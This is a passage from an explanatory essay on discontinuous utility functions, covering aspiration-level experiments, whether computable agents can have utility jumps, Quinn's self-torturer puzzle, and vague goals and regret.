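Such a jump can make the same person cautious in one situation and reckless in another. Suppose her target is £100, having £x is worth √(x/100), and reaching the target adds 1. The table shows how she responds to a fair coin toss that will win or lose her £10.

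| Money she has | Value of keeping it | Value of the coin toss | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 0.632 | 0.627 | Keep it |
| £90 | 0.949 | 1.447 | Toss |
| £105 | 2.025 | 1.524 | Keep it |

With £40 she is too far from the target for one toss to get her there, and the curve of the square root makes her mildly cautious. With £90 she gambles to reach £100, and with £105 she refuses because a loss might take her below it. Diecidue and van de Ven claim that their model can explain this mix of risk-seeking and risk-averse behaviour.

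*Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (2023) calculates what an investor should do when her utility jumps in this way at a target level of wealth and trading is costly. She tries to reach the target when her wealth is below it but well above zero, and borrows less when her wealth is close to zero, to avoid bankruptcy. Doubling the size of the jump brings her strategy closer to that of someone who cares only about reaching the target. She has a definite strategy despite the jump. Because her wealth moves randomly, her position is much like that of the drinker with the unsteady waiter.

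An experimenter can test for a jump in utility by using outcomes just above and just below the suspected target. Suppose the target is zero, so that people care especially about not losing money. One lottery pays £10.50 on heads and costs a penny on tails. Another pays £10 on heads and a penny on tails. If utility varies smoothly and not too steeply, the 2p difference on tails hardly matters, and the extra 50p on heads should make the first lottery more attractive. If there is a large jump at zero, the second lottery is better because it never loses money. Replacing the pennies with smaller amounts would not reduce the effect of the jump.

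Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win*, reported two experiments that used the jump in this general way to test for an aspiration level at zero, where researchers had often assumed one. The lotteries varied in their number of outcomes and in whether the probabilities were round numbers, because people might rely on a simple distinction between winning and losing only when the choice is complicated. Neither the simple nor the complicated lotteries supported an aspiration level at zero. The overall results fit prospect theory, in which losses matter more than gains of the same size and utility has a kink at zero but no jump.

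Another explanation Diecidue and colleagues give is that people have different aspiration levels. Suppose 100 people each have a jump in utility of the same size, but at 100 different amounts spread evenly between £0 and £10. Their average utility rises in a hundred tiny steps and is very hard to tell from a straight line. The experiments therefore count against a jump at zero shared by everyone, but they do not show that individuals have no jumps.

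The evidence is also mixed. In other experiments with fairly simple lotteries, most people chose a lottery with a lower chance of losing money over one with a higher average payoff and less variation. This preference disappeared when both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. A jump in utility at zero would explain that result, but so would a continuous utility function that rises extremely steeply near zero. No experiment with real coins can fully distinguish the two, because that would require arbitrarily small payments. The jumps these researchers look for also go upwards at a goal, so even clear evidence of them would not provide a real example of the drinker in the model glass.

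### Whether a computable agent can have a jump

In online discussions of artificial agents, some people have defended continuity by citing the theorem that every computable function of a real number is continuous. An artificial agent is presumably computable, meaning that a computer program could do whatever it does, so it seems that its utility function cannot have a jump.

The theorem depends on how a program receives a real number. Most real numbers have endless decimal expansions, so the program cannot read the whole number before it answers. It reads a series of approximations, each with a guaranteed accuracy, and prints approximations to the answer.

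Suppose that a program could compute the utility of the model glass by reading the amount of wine to within 0.1, then to within 0.01, and so on. For a full glass, all of these approximations may be exactly 1. The program has to print an estimate of the utility after reading finitely many of them. Say that it prints a number close to 0 after the sixth. The sixth approximation is accurate to within a millionth, so the same six approximations could also describe 0.9999999 of a glass. The program would then print a number close to 0 for an amount whose utility is almost 1. If it read more approximations before answering, it would make the same mistake for an amount closer to 1.

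The program can handle any level below the brim, because an accurate enough approximation shows that the glass is not full. It gets stuck only when the glass is exactly full, because no approximation can rule out a tiny gap.

This result is limited because the theorem assumes that the amount could be any real number and that the program must respond to its exact value. A program that receives a reading in whole millilitres can check whether the reading is 150 and return 0 if it is. Its utility function then jumps at 150 in the reading, the only quantity it can detect. If its utility depends on the true volume instead, the program has to act on an imperfect measurement, like the drinker with the unsteady waiter. It can still calculate a good target to any accuracy it needs without determining whether a particular glass is exactly full.

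The theorem also limits agents whose utility is continuous. No program can always determine from approximations whether two real numbers are equal, so even an agent that wants as much wine as possible cannot always tell whether two glasses contain the same amount. It can still choose well by accepting either glass once it is certain that the difference is small, and an agent whose utility jumps at a threshold can use similar shortcuts.

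A more basic objection is that the theorem is about what agents can compute, not what they should want. An agent that cannot calculate the utility of an exactly full glass has a reason to choose in another way, such as by stopping well short of the brim, but no reason to like full glasses more. And if the theorem did show that no agent can have the drinker's preferences, nobody would be guilty of the irrationality that the wine-glass argument alleges. One defender of the computability argument suggested that someone might exploit an agent that spends forever trying to evaluate a state at the jump. Such an agent would do badly, but it could avoid this by setting itself a time limit.

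### Steps too small to notice

A threshold may be impossible to find because no small step seems to matter. This is true for the self-torturer in Quinn's 1990 puzzle, who earns $10,000 each time he accepts an increase in current too small to feel, but the puzzle does not involve discontinuous utility.

If Quinn's self-torturer had a utility function, the total harm of going from no pain to excruciating pain would have to come from the steps in between. In a version of the case with continuous settings, each small step would do a little of the harm if the function had no jumps. If it had a jump, some arbitrarily small step would do a fixed amount. But the self-torturer thinks that no single step does any harm, even though all of them together do a great deal. His preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them, with or without jumps.

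Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), discuss an attempt by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy to replace these preferences with ordinary ones. Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine a trial period in which the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time. At the next setting, the figures might be 96% and 4%. He cannot feel this difference on any one occasion, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. If we count a slight pain as 1 and a moderate pain as 2, the average rises from 1.037 to 1.040. A thousand such steps would add three grades of pain.

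He should therefore expect each step to do some harm, and at some setting the expected harm of the next step will outweigh the $10,000. Suppose, for example, that his utility at setting s, in units of $10,000, is s − s²/400. It is highest at setting 200, where he has $2 million and pain that he would pay $1 million to avoid. At setting 1000, he would pay $15 million to go back to the start without his winnings. Setting 200 is a hidden tipping point, but his utility doesn't jump there. It changes by only $25 between 199 and 200, and by the same amount between 200 and 201.

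Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the puzzle. The self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and then it does not matter that he would describe the settings differently on other occasions. They also give the example of a smoker who prefers smoking the next cigarette to not smoking it, but does not think the pleasure of all her cigarettes is worth dying early. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure and has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, each choice she faces is exactly like the last, so there is no hidden point at which the balance could shift against smoking.

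The stopping rule for unknown thresholds gives the same result. The drinker with the cracking glass also faces a constant danger, but she has more to lose as the glass fills, so she eventually stops. The smoker's chance of cancer, possible loss and pleasure stay the same with each cigarette, so under the rule she should smoke either every cigarette or none. If one cigarette is worth its risk, any number are, because the chance of cancer from N cigarettes is at most N times the chance from one. An expected-utility maximiser therefore cannot share the smoker's preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman regard those preferences as ordinary and not obviously irrational, and take this as a reason to look beyond the standard theory. A defender of the theory would say that the smoker has underestimated the harm of one cigarette because that harm is so small.

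Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is that the self-torturer has a *vague* goal, which no particular step completes or ruins. Someone writing a good book also has such a goal. She has to work on many occasions, but she could skip any one of them and still finish the book. On many of those occasions she would rather do something else, and if she always did, there would be no book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tenenbaum and Raffman think that having such a goal permits her to do less than what would be best at a given moment. Rationality requires her to use this permission often enough to finish the book, but not at any particular time, and she may not need a plan. Similarly, someone who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web only has to stop early enough to finish it, although one more second of browsing would never make the difference.

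A drinker who wants to enjoy the evening without getting drunk is in this position. No single sip makes her drunk, but enough sips will. Her utility does not fall sharply at 431 millilitres, since she does not care about that particular drop. By contrast, the drinker in the model glass example knows exactly which drop will lose her everything. Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice would still suit her, since she only needs to stop in good time, not at a particular level.

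Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, there is an exact amount of wine at which the drinker becomes drunk. If crossing that boundary were what she cared about, her utility would jump at an unknown point, and she could use the rule for unknown thresholds to decide when to stop. But she probably cares about the headache, the slurred speech and the embarrassment, all of which get worse by degrees. If so, her utility function is continuous and she has an ordinary best place to stop. Richard Yetter Chappell has suggested that most goals that people call vague are really graded in this way.

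Chrisoula Andreou discusses Chappell's suggestion in *Regret, Sub-optimality, and Vagueness* (2019), and thinks that overindulging can be both vague and graded. Her main question is when people can reasonably regret a choice they still endorse. She understands regret as, roughly, mourning a good that one gave up. On a common view, this makes sense only if that good was of a different kind from what one got instead. A person who chooses a beach holiday over a painting course may be glad of her choice and still miss the painting, because time on the beach is not a substitute for it.

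Andreou argues that someone can endorse a choice and still regret the good they gave up, even if it doesn't differ in kind from what they chose. She first imagines a series of ever-better options, then considers the vague goal of eating crisps without overindulging. However many crisps someone eats, they would have preferred one more, even if they know they could have stopped at other points. But if they always acted on this preference, they would overindulge. They can therefore endorse stopping when they did and still regret missing the next crisp, which would have been just like the others.

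The same is true of the drinker who stops at 0.99 of a glass. The wine she gave up was no different from the wine she drank, and she may regret missing it without thinking she chose badly. Her regret does not depend on the jump in utility at a full glass, because the crisp eater feels the same regret, although no single crisp would have spoiled her evening.
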